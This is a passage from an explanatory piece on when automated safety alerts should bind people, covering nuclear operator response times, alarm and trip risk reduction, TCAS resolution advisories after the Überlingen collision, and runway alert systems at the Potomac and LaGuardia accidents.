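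In American nuclear practice, the time required depends on the type of event. The 1984 edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, set time tests for deciding whether a safety action may be left to an operator or must be automatic. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) reports the times in the 1994 edition, which drew on simulator measurements.

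| Expected frequency of the event | Diagnosis | One simple action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 reactor-years | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Once in 10 to 100 reactor-years | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Once in 100 to 1,000,000 reactor-years | 20 minutes | 6 minutes | 26 minutes |

Each further manipulation adds a minute. Lee and colleagues, who worked for a Korean engineering company, argued that assuming 30 minutes for every event was too cautious. A simulated accident looks worse when nobody intervenes for half an hour, which reduces the calculated safety margin. They gave the example of a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor circuit. Regulators let the analysis of the American reference design assume operator action after 10 minutes, while the analysis for Korean plants with the same type of reactor, based on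 that design, assumed 30.

The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate and validate the time that manual actions require.

ONR also accepts that some people can respond in much less than 30 minutes. A crane driver, for example, is already controlling the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right response is always to stop. A reactor operator may have to work out which of many faults has occurred before they can act safely. The time a person needs therefore depends largely on how much they have to diagnose.

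### How much credit an operator's response earns

Chemical engineers use the term *process safety time* for the time a fault takes to become a dangerous event if no safety system acts. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, measure it from the alarm and estimate it as

(dangerous value − alarm value) / rate of change.

One of Akintoye and Harrow's examples is a gas compressor whose outlet is normally at 62°C, with an alarm at 80°C and a limit of 120°C. If a fault made the temperature rise by 4°C a minute, the operator would have 10 minutes between the alarm and the limit. Lowering the alarm to 70°C would add two and a half minutes, but the alarm would then be only 8°C above the normal temperature, so harmless variation would set it off more often. They follow this first estimate with a computer simulation, because real temperatures and pressures seldom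 change at a steady rate.

An industry guideline cited in one study says an operator should have at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. In the study's simulations of a compressor, a rise in column pressure and a fall in liquid level, operators had much less time, so the researchers concluded that an alarm would not be an effective safeguard in any of the three cases. Other companies accept shorter times. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, an article by the consultancy The Petro Solutions, gives 10 to 15 minutes as a typical minimum for an action from the control room.

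An operator who has enough time can still fail. Layer of protection analysis multiplies the expected frequency of a dangerous fault by the chance that each safeguard fails. Analysts commonly assume that an operator responds successfully to an alarm 90% of the time, which reduces the estimated risk by a factor of 10. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether companies do enough to ensure that success rate. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies count no risk reduction from alarms, while others count a reduction by a factor of up to 100.

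Suppose a fault raises the pressure in a vessel to a dangerous level once every five years, and a relief valve fails to release it one time in 100. An explosion would then happen about once in 500 years. The company will tolerate one in 100,000 years, so it needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 200. An alarm that gives the operator enough time to respond provides a factor of 10, and an automatic trip, which shuts the process down, must provide the remaining 20. If the operator has too little time, the alarm doesn't count toward the reduction, and the trip must provide the full factor of 200.

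The British Health and Safety Executive's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm and its operator as a low-integrity safeguard if they are claimed to reduce risk by a factor of no more than 10. Anyone who claims a larger reduction must treat the combination as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems. That requires much stronger evidence that the sensor, the alarm and the person will all work. It does not always require an automatic trip, because an operator may still be part of the system.

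Plants often use an alarm and a trip in sequence. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the engineering magazine PTQ, describes how a process passes the alarm setting first, then the trip setting, and finally reaches an unsafe state. If the compressor tripped at 110°C, the operator would have 7.5 of the 10 minutes to solve the problem, and the trip would have the other 2.5 to stop the machine. The plant's safety would therefore not depend on the operator responding in time.

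### Safety integrity levels and voting

The trip can fail too. IEC 61511 grades automatic safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). For functions that rarely have to act, the SIL depends on how often they fail when needed.

| Level | Failures when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
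| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

In the pressure example, a trip that must reduce the risk by a factor of 20 needs SIL 1. If the alarm isn't counted as reducing the risk, the trip must reduce it by a factor of 200 and needs SIL 2. But the SIL describes only how often the trip fails to act, so a trip with a high SIL could still shut the plant down repeatedly and needlessly. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper on alarms by the safety company exida, estimates that a safety trip can cost an oil refinery more than $1 million an hour in lost production.

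Engineers can reduce both kinds of error by having several sensors vote. In *two-out-of-three voting*, the plant trips when any two of three sensors detect a danger. Suppose the sensors fail independently, and each has a 1% chance of missing a danger and a 1% chance of giving a false signal when the plant is safe.

| Trip when danger is detected by | Missed trips | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor | 1% | 1% |
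| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three voting misses slightly more dangers than tripping on either of two sensors, but it causes about 67 times fewer spurious trips because a false signal from one sensor isn't enough to shut down the plant.

These figures depend heavily on the sensors failing independently. If 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a calibration mistake, the rate of missed trips rises from 0.03% to about 0.08%. Different safeguards can also fail in the same accident. Akintoye and Harrow recount that a level sensor failed at the Buncefield oil depot in England, so no alarm sounded as a tank filled. An independent switch should then have shut off the flow, but it also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

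Voting among sensors cannot supply information that none of them collects. TCAS could have three accurate measurements of another aircraft's position and still not detect that the pilots can see each other and are keeping a safe distance.

### When a short time budget is a good enough reason

A short time budget is a reason to doubt the person's decision, but it is no evidence that the machine's decision is right. If people have no time to tell true alerts from false ones, the earlier comparison of a mandate with discretion reduces to a simpler test. A mandate is then better only if

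p > C / (L + C)

where p is again the share of true alerts, L the loss prevented and C the cost of obeying a false alert. If L and C are equal, more than half of the alerts must be true. If L is 100 times C, about 1% is enough. Time pressure lowers the standard that the machine has to meet, because it no longer competes with a capable human judge, but it still has to do better than nothing.

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered requiring more automation, it compared the reliability of people and machines. NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. On these figures, the machine is 100 times as reliable as the operators at first and still ten times as reliable when they have more time. The operators' higher failure rate early on strengthens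 the case for automation, but the case rests on the difference in reliability throughout. The figures were rough assumptions, and they do not compare how often people and machines would act unnecessarily.

The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without imposing new requirements. Its staff concluded that plants had addressed the concern in other ways, including better training, plant-specific simulators and symptom-based emergency procedures. Under these procedures, operators respond to readings such as a falling water level without first identifying the cause. This shortens the diagnosis and leaves the action to a person.

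Sometimes a person cannot respond in time and the alert is too unreliable to be made binding, so the designer has to change the system itself. In its advice on severe accidents, ONR expects a company to change a plant's design or the way the plant is run if the company cannot justify its claims about what operators will do. A larger reserve of cooling water, for example, would give the operators more time before they had to act.

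## Why does a collision alert now outrank the air traffic controller?

A nuclear plant can store more cooling water to give its operators time, but pilots flying towards another airliner have no comparable way to gain time. The two aircraft may close at up to 1,200 knots, the fastest approach that TCAS can handle, which is a nautical mile every three seconds. Meanwhile, the pilots may receive one instruction from the air traffic controller and the opposite one from TCAS. In the early 2000s the rules did not make clear which to follow. A crew that followed the controller in 2001 narrowly avoided a collision, and another that did so in 2002 collided with the other aircraft.

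### How TCAS arrives at a command

TCAS measures the distance to nearby aircraft by timing the replies from their transponders, which usually contain the aircraft's altitude too. It is much worse at estimating direction. An aircraft converging at a right angle can appear on the cockpit display to be converging at 45 degrees, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024). TCAS therefore commands climbs and descents but never turns.

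TCAS next divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left until the closest approach. Two airliners meeting head-on at a combined 900 knots cover a quarter of a nautical mile each second. At cruising altitude, they receive a traffic advisory when they are 12 miles apart and a resolution advisory (RA) at 8.75 miles. Time is a poor guide when aircraft converge slowly. If one overtakes another at 36 knots, 35 seconds corresponds to only 0.35 miles, and a slight turn could close that gap much sooner. TCAS therefore also uses a fixed distance for slow approaches. The FAA gives these thresholds:

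| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory (seconds before closest approach) | RA (seconds before closest approach) | RA distance for slow approaches (nautical miles) | Vertical threshold for an RA (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 0.20 | 600 |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.35 | 600 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 | 25 | 0.55 | 600 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 | 30 | 0.80 | 600 |
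| 20,000 to 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 700 |

An RA also requires the predicted vertical gap to be smaller than the figure in the last column. (A newer system, ACAS X, estimates the risk of collision without using these thresholds directly.)

TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent, and prefers the direction that does not take the aircraft through the other's altitude. If both aircraft have TCAS, one unit usually identifies the threat slightly before the other. It chooses a direction and transmits it, and the second unit then has to choose the opposite. Occasionally both units choose a climb at the same moment. Each transponder has a unique numerical address, and the unit with the higher address then switches to a descent.

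TCAS keeps recalculating after the first command. If the gap is not opening fast enough, it can strengthen "climb" to "increase climb", which raises the required rate from 1,500 to 2,500 feet a minute. It can weaken the command once there is enough room. It can also reverse a climb into a descent, coordinating the change with the other aircraft. The crew hears "clear of conflict" when the danger has passed.

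### One crew follows TCAS, the other the controller

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 carrying 427 people from Tokyo was on a course that crossed the path of a Japan Airlines DC-10. According to the accident database Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller noticed the conflict but told the 747, rather than the DC-10, to descend. TCAS then commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10 crew obeyed. FlightGlobal (2001) reported that the 747 crew could see the other aircraft and decided to ignore the command, so both aircraft were descending.

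Fullbrook (2002) puts the gap between the two aircraft at 10 metres, though other accounts of the investigation give 20 to 60 metres vertically and more than 100 metres horizontally. According to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, the 747's last avoiding manoeuvre injured 100 people on board. In an interim report that June, the investigators blamed a combination of communication mix-ups and manoeuvring against the TCAS command. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) reports that they also asked the government to study how pilots react to these alerts.

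Their final report was not yet out when the same conflict of instructions arose over Überlingen. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the final minute before the collision. The table also includes the time that Kuchar and Drumm give for the controller's instruction.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | The DHL crew hears "traffic, traffic" |
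| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands the DHL jet to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 22 | TCAS commands the DHL jet to descend faster |
| 13 | The DHL crew tells the controller about its TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The DHL pilots switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the first command, and 12 seconds later they were descending at 1,500 feet a minute. In the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know TCAS had issued any command until the DHL crew told him, 23 seconds after receiving theirs.

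The BFU listed the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS command as an immediate cause, along with the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time. But it also said that, taken together, the rules issued by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, the TCAS manufacturer and airlines were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ICAO's wording was ambiguous, so national regulators and equipment makers interpreted it differently. The Tupolev crew therefore had no clear rule on whether to follow TCAS or the controller.

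### Why one crew's choice endangers the other

Suppose two airliners are cruising at the same height. TCAS commands aircraft A to climb and aircraft B to descend, 35 seconds before they would meet. A crew that responds as the designers assume will climb or descend about 700 feet in that time. The table shows the vertical distance between the aircraft when they pass, assuming a crew that disobeys moves just as far in the wrong direction.

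| | Crew B obeys and descends | Crew B disobeys and climbs |
|---|---|---|
| **Crew A obeys and climbs** | 1,400 feet | 0 feet |
| **Crew A disobeys and descends** | 0 feet | 1,400 feet |

The alert's commands protect both aircraft if both crews obey, but if one crew obeys and the other does the opposite, the aircraft meet at the same height. They would also miss each other if both crews did the opposite, but neither crew could count on that because it doesn't know what the other will do. If one crew obeyed and the other stayed level, the aircraft would pass 700 feet apart, half the separation they would have if both obeyed.

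When a collision alert conflicts with a controller's instruction, it matters more that all crews follow the same source than which source they follow. TCAS is the better choice because it can instruct both crews almost at once, while a controller would have to notice the danger, work out a solution and then radio each crew in turn. TCAS also has better data. It updates the other aircraft's position every second and receives altitudes from modern transponders in steps of 25 feet, which the FAA describes as more current and precise than the controller's display. Nothing automatically informs the controller of a resolution advisory, so the controller may contradict it without knowing.

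Disobedience that looks rare for one crew is more common for a pair. If each crew independently obeys 90% of the time, both obey in 81% of encounters, and exactly one disobeys in 18%. The earlier comparison of a mandate with discretion counted pilots' ability to recognise false alerts as a benefit of discretion. When TCAS coordinates two aircraft, however, a pilot's mistake also endangers people in the other aircraft, whose crew had no part in the decision. This problem remains even when the crews can see each other's aircraft. In 2001, the 747 crew could see the DC-10 but could not tell that TCAS had told its pilots to descend.

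### The rule and its exceptions

The Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission dated its final report on the Japanese near-collision 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. Fullbrook reported that the commission's investigators wanted international rules to rank collision-avoidance commands above the controller's instructions. ICAO amended its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's encyclopedia entry, *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*.

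The airlines' trade association, IATA, and the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol produced guidance for airlines based on the ICAO provisions. IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* requires crews to act on a resolution advisory (RA) at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless the manoeuvre would endanger their own aircraft.

The FAA also ranks an RA above any controller's instruction, right-of-way rules and assigned routes, but below a stall warning, a wind shear warning (for a sudden change in the wind) or a terrain warning to pull up. When one of those warnings sounds, TCAS automatically stops issuing RAs until 10 seconds after the warning ends, so the crew does not have to rank competing alarms during an emergency.

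American guidance leaves more room for visual judgement. Pilots may choose not to follow an RA if they can ensure separation through "definitive visual acquisition of the aircraft causing the RA". The FAA limits this exception to cases where the crew has no doubt that it is looking at the right aircraft and that the aircraft poses no danger, and where there are no other complications. It warns that height differences are hard to judge by eye, especially at cruising altitude or without a clear horizon, and that the other aircraft may be about to follow a command of its own. Pilots who choose not to respond take over responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

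The exception is much easier to defend when a crew maintains its path than when it manoeuvres against the command. *Appreciating Value* (Rosenkrans, 2011) quotes an FAA report from that year that ruled out ever manoeuvring opposite to an RA. The American guidance of 2011 also suggested that pilots could switch off RAs and keep only traffic advisories when flying close to other aircraft in good visibility or approaching closely spaced parallel runways. The 2024 guidance no longer names those two situations and asks crews to keep RAs on as much as possible, but it still allows an airline to identify airports or procedures where unwanted RAs are especially likely.

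The FAA's guidance is formally advisory and leaves the crew responsible for a safe flight, but the FAA has also changed the consequences of following an alert. It does not take enforcement action solely because of a TCAS event if the crew had the required training and equipment and had been following its clearance beforehand. Once a crew reports a resolution advisory, the controller must not issue an instruction that contradicts it. After the crew starts the manoeuvre, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others until, for example, it has returned to its assigned altitude. Without these provisions, pilots might hesitate to leave an assigned altitude for fear of punishment, and controllers might feel obliged to intervene.

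### What version 7.1 changed

Ranking TCAS above the controller does not help when a crew still flies against its TCAS command. Over Überlingen, TCAS could in theory have saved both aircraft by reversing its commands, so that the Tupolev was told to descend, as its crew was already doing, and the DHL jet to climb.

Version 7, the TCAS software of the time, allowed a reversal only under four conditions: the aircraft with the lower transponder address had to start it, the existing command had to be leading to too little separation, the reversed command had to be expected to provide enough, and the aircraft had to be at least 100 feet apart vertically. The Tupolev had the lower address, but its TCAS calculated its path as if the crew were climbing as commanded, and so predicted until the last few seconds that the aircraft would miss each other. Kuchar and Drumm explain that even if the DHL jet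 had had the lower address, the 100-foot condition would have blocked a reversal, because the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically throughout the encounter.

Researchers monitoring European airspace identified ten events, including the Überlingen collision, in which one aircraft moved against its TCAS command, TCAS did not reverse the command, and a near miss or collision followed. Eurocontrol estimated that such situations arose more than 50 times a year in Europe and could cause a collision every four years. They could also arise when no crew disobeyed a command. Near Boston in April 2005, an aircraft obeyed a command to descend while a second aircraft, which had no TCAS, also descended, presumably because its pilot had seen the first and was trying to avoid it. TCAS reversed the command only as the two passed each other, 100 feet apart vertically.

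As a remedy, Eurocontrol proposed that TCAS check whether its own aircraft was following the command and, if not, predict the aircraft's path from its current vertical speed. The proposal also removed the 100-foot condition. Lincoln Laboratory, the American research centre where Kuchar and Drumm worked, simulated encounters in which one of two equipped aircraft disobeyed. In the simulations where the change made a difference, it increased vertical separation in 92% of cases. It prevented a near collision in 22% of cases and caused a near collision in 2%.

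Version 7.1, introduced in 2010, added new reversal logic for these cases. It also replaced the spoken command "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old command always meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but it didn't say so, and some crews made the situation worse by increasing their vertical speed. Rosenkrans reports that a disadvantage of the new command is that controllers would see more aircraft level off unexpectedly. In 2024 the FAA still permitted two older versions of TCAS in American airspace, although aircraft using one of them could not enter the high-altitude airspace where vertical separation is reduced.

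### How much safer does obedience make people?

The main measure of the safety benefit is the *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS / probability without TCAS

A near mid-air collision here means two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A ratio of 1 means TCAS makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it makes flying more dangerous.

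The ratio has two parts. The *unresolved* part counts near collisions that TCAS fails to prevent, and the *induced* part counts those it causes in encounters that would otherwise have passed safely. Suppose that 1,000 encounters in a large sample would end in near collisions without TCAS. With TCAS, 15 of them still do, and so do five other encounters that would have been safe. The unresolved part is 0.015, the induced part is 0.005 and the risk ratio is 0.02. The induced part deserves separate attention when a regulator makes an alert binding, because the rule then requires people to make the manoeuvres that cause those near collisions.

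Mid-air collisions are too rare to show how much TCAS reduces the risk, so analysts simulate encounters. Analysts at Lincoln Laboratory extracted close encounters from thousands of hours of radar data and used them to generate realistic new ones. They ran each encounter with and without TCAS, using the same software that aircraft carry. For European airspace, TCAS reduced the risk by a factor of about 50 (a risk ratio of about 0.02) when both aircraft had it and both pilots responded properly, but only by a factor of about four (0.23) if one pilot did not respond.

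These figures make a strong case for a mandate, though the better figure assumes full compliance. If one crew failed to respond in a tenth of encounters, the average ratio would be 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.041, about twice the figure for full compliance. Slow responses also increase the risk, and the Boston data described earlier suggest that few pilots react as promptly and firmly as TCAS assumes. Kuchar and Drumm report an extreme example from simulations of Global Hawk, a large military drone piloted from the ground. The risk rose sharply when the response took longer than 10 to 15 seconds, and with a long enough delay, following TCAS could be more dangerous than not having it.

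### Alerts between properly separated aircraft

Most resolution advisories near American airports probably arise from normal, safe procedures rather than from a failure of air traffic control. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) examined 36,689 of them, recorded in 2008 and 2009 around Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Dallas and in Southern California. The aircraft passed about 500 feet apart vertically in 66% of cases and about 1,000 feet apart in another 7%, both standard distances in American airspace. The link to normal procedures was inferred from the flight paths, and some aircraft may have ended up at those distances by chance.

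The 500-foot cases occur because American procedures allow 500 feet of vertical separation between an airliner flying on instruments and a small aircraft whose pilot is navigating by sight, while TCAS's alert thresholds are 600 feet or more. The 1,000-foot cases usually involve an aircraft that is about to level off above or below another, because TCAS cannot predict that it will level off.

Many of the alerts are unnecessary, but a mandate to obey them often requires little of the crew. About 40 to 45% of all RAs told the crew only to avoid changing its vertical speed. Another 20% or so called for a slower climb or descent, which a crew about to level off was already planning. Only about 35% called for a climb or descent. In terms of the earlier inequality, the share of true alerts is low, but the harm from obeying a false one is often close to zero. Even when aircraft are properly separated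 by 500 feet, a reminder to hold the present path may be useful, because a sudden manoeuvre by either crew would leave little time for a second warning.

The FAA rejects the term "nuisance alert" for an unwanted RA because TCAS is working as designed and a crew may not be able to tell in real time whether the threat is real. It wants pilots to obey these alerts too, and to prevent some of them by climbing or descending at less than 1,500 feet a minute in the last 1,000 feet before they level off.

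## Why do alerts near the ground and on runways mostly stay advisory?

At cruising altitude a pilot must obey a TCAS resolution advisory (RA), but TCAS issues none in roughly the last minute before landing. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the heights at which TCAS stops issuing RAs.

| Height above ground | What TCAS stops issuing |
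|---|---|
| 1,450 feet | Commands to descend faster |
| 1,100 feet | All commands to descend |
| 1,000 feet | All RAs |
| 500 feet | The spoken part of traffic advisories |

Each limit varies by about 100 feet either way. For example, RAs stop at 900 feet when the aircraft is descending and start at 1,100 feet when it is climbing.

The risk of hitting the ground explains the limits in the first two rows. An aircraft at 1,450 feet that followed a command to descend faster, at 2,500 feet a minute, would hit the ground in 35 seconds. That risk is no reason to withhold a command to climb, and the NTSB traces the 1,000-foot limit to unwanted alerts instead. When engineers set that limit, aircraft waiting to depart triggered RAs in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes it possible to filter out many of these alerts, but nobody lowered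 the limit.

Other unwanted alerts would remain, especially in the dense traffic around airports, where pilots often keep their distance by eye.

### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was turning to land at Reagan National Airport when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet's crew had received a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, but the jet was too low for a resolution advisory (RA) to follow.

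Under the airline's manual, pilots were never to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The words "traffic, traffic" did not indicate where the helicopter was, so the pilots had to find it on a cockpit display and then search for it outside, in the dark, while lining up with a short runway. The NTSB had two crews from the same airline try this in a simulator. One captain looked ahead, saw only the river, and then looked right only because he knew how the accident had happened. The other captain searched for traffic, found he was too high and abandoned the landing. Both pilots in his crew rated the workload 7 out of 10, a level they could not tolerate.

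Investigators also asked five of the airline's pilots about the heights at which TCAS withholds alerts. Only one knew the limit for RAs. A pilot who does not know it may take the absence of a command to mean that the other aircraft is no threat.

The controller's radar display also gave a conflict alert, and he responded about six seconds later, after finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Seventeen seconds before the collision, he told the Black Hawk to pass behind the jet. One of the Black Hawk's crew pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds during the message, and the crew never received the words "pass behind".

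Conflict alerts were routine in that tower. In the half hour before the accident, they were audible in the background of 18 of the controllers' transmissions, though some alerts lasted through several. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of these alerts are nuisance alerts, but that is a weak reason to leave them advisory. If 13% of alerts are true and nobody has time to judge which, obeying them all is better if a collision is more than about seven times as bad as a needless response. The greater obstacle to making them binding is that a conflict alert contains no command to obey. Three different methods of predicting a conflict all produce the same sound and flashing letters, so the controller has to judge how serious the conflict is, choose an instruction and radio it to the crew.

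### What lower limits might have done

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the Washington encounter with different equipment, running each version at least 100 times with varying measurement errors. Four versions used ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS. ACAS X has one variant for airliners (Xa) and another, still in development, for helicopters (Xr). The table shows three of the results.

| Equipment | Reduction in the risk of a near mid-air collision |
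|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with RAs down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with RAs down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with the jet's TCAS unchanged | More than 50% |

The simulated pilots obeyed every initial resolution advisory after five seconds, but few of the pilots recorded around Boston did. The simulations also covered only one encounter, in which a command was needed, so they don't measure how many needless climbs a lower limit would cause elsewhere. An airliner descending at 700 feet a minute takes about 50 seconds to go from 900 to 300 feet, so a false alert could interrupt every landing for nearly another minute.

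ACAS Xa should give fewer false alerts. In the studies the NTSB cites, it reduced alerts by 65% and improved safety by 20%. But it has the same low-altitude limits as TCAS, and no airline was using it at the time of the NTSB's report. The board recommended that the FAA evaluate lower limits for ACAS X and require them only if they proved safe.

### Earlier warnings and the bills in Congress

The NTSB also recommended better advisory alerts. It wanted traffic advisories to announce the other aircraft's bearing, distance and relative altitude, and whether it is climbing or descending. It also wanted aircraft in busy airspace to carry *ADS-B In*, which receives the position reports that most aircraft there must already broadcast using ADS-B Out.

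With ADS-B In and spoken alerts, the jet's crew would have heard a warning 59 seconds before the collision that placed the traffic straight ahead, low and three miles away, and a second warning at 35 seconds. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position that night, but ground stations could have relayed it from radar. If a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to avoid an aircraft, as the FAA says, the crew's actual 19 seconds gave them 6.5 seconds to find the helicopter, while 59 seconds would have given them more than 46. Australian research quoted by the NTSB found that a traffic alert makes a pilot's search eight times as effective.

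An alert still has to reach the pilot. The helicopter's crew carried tablets with an app that could have displayed a warning 48 seconds before the collision, but their helmets could not receive the tablets' sound. Other pilots in the battalion told investigators that they did not watch their tablets on these low routes because flying took all their attention.

ADS-B In gives no manoeuvre commands, and FAA guidance says pilots should not use its display to depart from a controller's clearance. Congress has nevertheless spent most of its effort on requiring ADS-B In. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* reports that the Senate unanimously passed a mandate, the ROTOR Act, in December 2025, but the bill failed in the House by one vote after the Pentagon withdrew its support. AVweb's *NTSB: ALERT Act Falls Short Of Safety Recommendations* reports that the bill needed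 a two-thirds majority and that opponents objected to the cost for airlines. Sam Graves, the chairman of the House transportation committee, called ADS-B an "emerging technology", although American controllers began using it in 2001.

The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. In February, the NTSB (2026) had objected that the bill as introduced did not mandate ADS-B In. The NTSB also noted that this version required only a study of whether lower limits for RAs were feasible.

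On 17 November 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced that House and Senate negotiators had agreed in principle to require ADS-B In. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still negotiating the rules for military aircraft, and AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* reported that the bill had no text yet. The military rules were still unsettled in early December, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. If the bill passes on these terms, pilots near the ground will get earlier and more useful warnings, but they will still have to decide what to do.

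The FAA has reduced the need for last-second alerts at Reagan National. KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that controllers there are no longer allowed to rely solely on pilots to see and avoid each other.

### Who receives a runway alert?

Runways need separate alerting systems because aircraft on or just above them are too low for RAs. According to AviationPros, American airports had 1,636 *runway incursions* in 2025, cases in which an aircraft, vehicle or person was wrongly on a runway. Three systems warn of incursions, and each alerts different people.

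| System | Who receives the alert | What that person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ASDE-X | Controller | Choose an instruction and radio it |
| Runway status lights | Driver or pilot about to use the runway | Stop at a red light |
| SURF-A | Flight crew | Decide whether to stop, continue or climb away |

ASDE-X, an airport surveillance system, tracks aircraft and vehicles with radar and radio sensors and sounds an alarm in the tower. Runway status lights are set into the pavement and turn red automatically when the runway is unsafe to enter. Pilots must obey a red light even if a controller has cleared them to proceed, just as they must follow a resolution advisory (RA) over a controller's instruction in the air. When the lights are off, pilots still need the controller's clearance.

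Honeywell's SURF-A software uses transponder data to give spoken cockpit warnings such as "traffic on runway". In spring 2026 it was still awaiting FAA approval. Honeywell's Thea Feyereisen argues that a tower alarm loses time because the controller has to take it in and then wait for a gap on the radio.

Honeywell's main example comes from Austin in early 2023. A FedEx cargo aircraft was landing in fog on a runway where a Southwest Airlines jet was still waiting to take off. Controllers had cleared both, and the FedEx pilot pulled up after glimpsing the other aircraft's wing at the last moment. Honeywell re-enacted the incident with a Boeing 757 in 2025 and puts the gain from SURF-A at 28 seconds. This is the manufacturer's own figure for a single case. Austin's controllers had no surface tracking system at the time, so the 28 seconds is the gain over having no alert at all. A tower alarm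 would also have gained some of that time.

### The collision at LaGuardia

On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landed at LaGuardia and hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway, killing both pilots. The airport had both ASDE-X and runway status lights. The truck was responding to a United Airlines aircraft whose crew had reported fumes or smoke. AVweb gives the NTSB's first timings from the jet's cockpit voice recorder.

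| Seconds before the recording ended | Event |
|---|---|
| 63 | Another radio call blocks a transmission from an airport vehicle |
| 20 | The tower clears the truck to cross |
| 9 | The tower tells the truck to stop |
| 8 | The jet's wheels touch down |
| 6 | The first officer hands control to the captain |
| 4 | The tower tells the truck to stop again |

The recording may have continued after the impact. Reuters' *NTSB says runway safety system did not activate*, which covers the preliminary report of April 2026, puts the touchdown only about two seconds before the collision. If both accounts are right, the recording continued for about six seconds after the jet hit the truck, and the first call to stop came about three seconds before the impact.

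ASDE-X gave no alert. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that vehicles close together near the runway kept merging and separating in the tracking data, so the system could not form a high-confidence track. The truck had no transponder to transmit its position. The FAA had encouraged airports to install transponders on fire trucks but had not required it.

The red lights worked. Reuters reports that they stayed on until about three seconds before the collision, and they are designed to turn off two to three seconds before an aircraft reaches each intersection. The truck therefore entered the runway with clearance from the tower but against a red light, which should have overridden the clearance. The NTSB will have to explain in its final report why the crew did not stop.

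The radio calls came late, and the first was unclear. The truck's turret operator heard "stop stop stop" but did not know whom it was for. He understood only when the controller repeated it with the truck's name, and he then noticed that they were already on the runway.

A cockpit alert might not have helped either, because SURF-A relies on transponders and this truck had none. AviationPros notes that even with a transponder, a warning might have reached the pilots too late, since the tower cleared the truck to cross only 12 seconds before touchdown.

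### A false alarm in Boston

On 20 June 2026, a false cockpit warning helped put two airliners on a collision course at Boston's Logan airport. *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm* (Cooper, 2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary findings. The controller had cleared a Delta flight to land behind a small aircraft. A little over a minute later, he cleared an American Airlines flight to take off on a runway that crossed Delta's.

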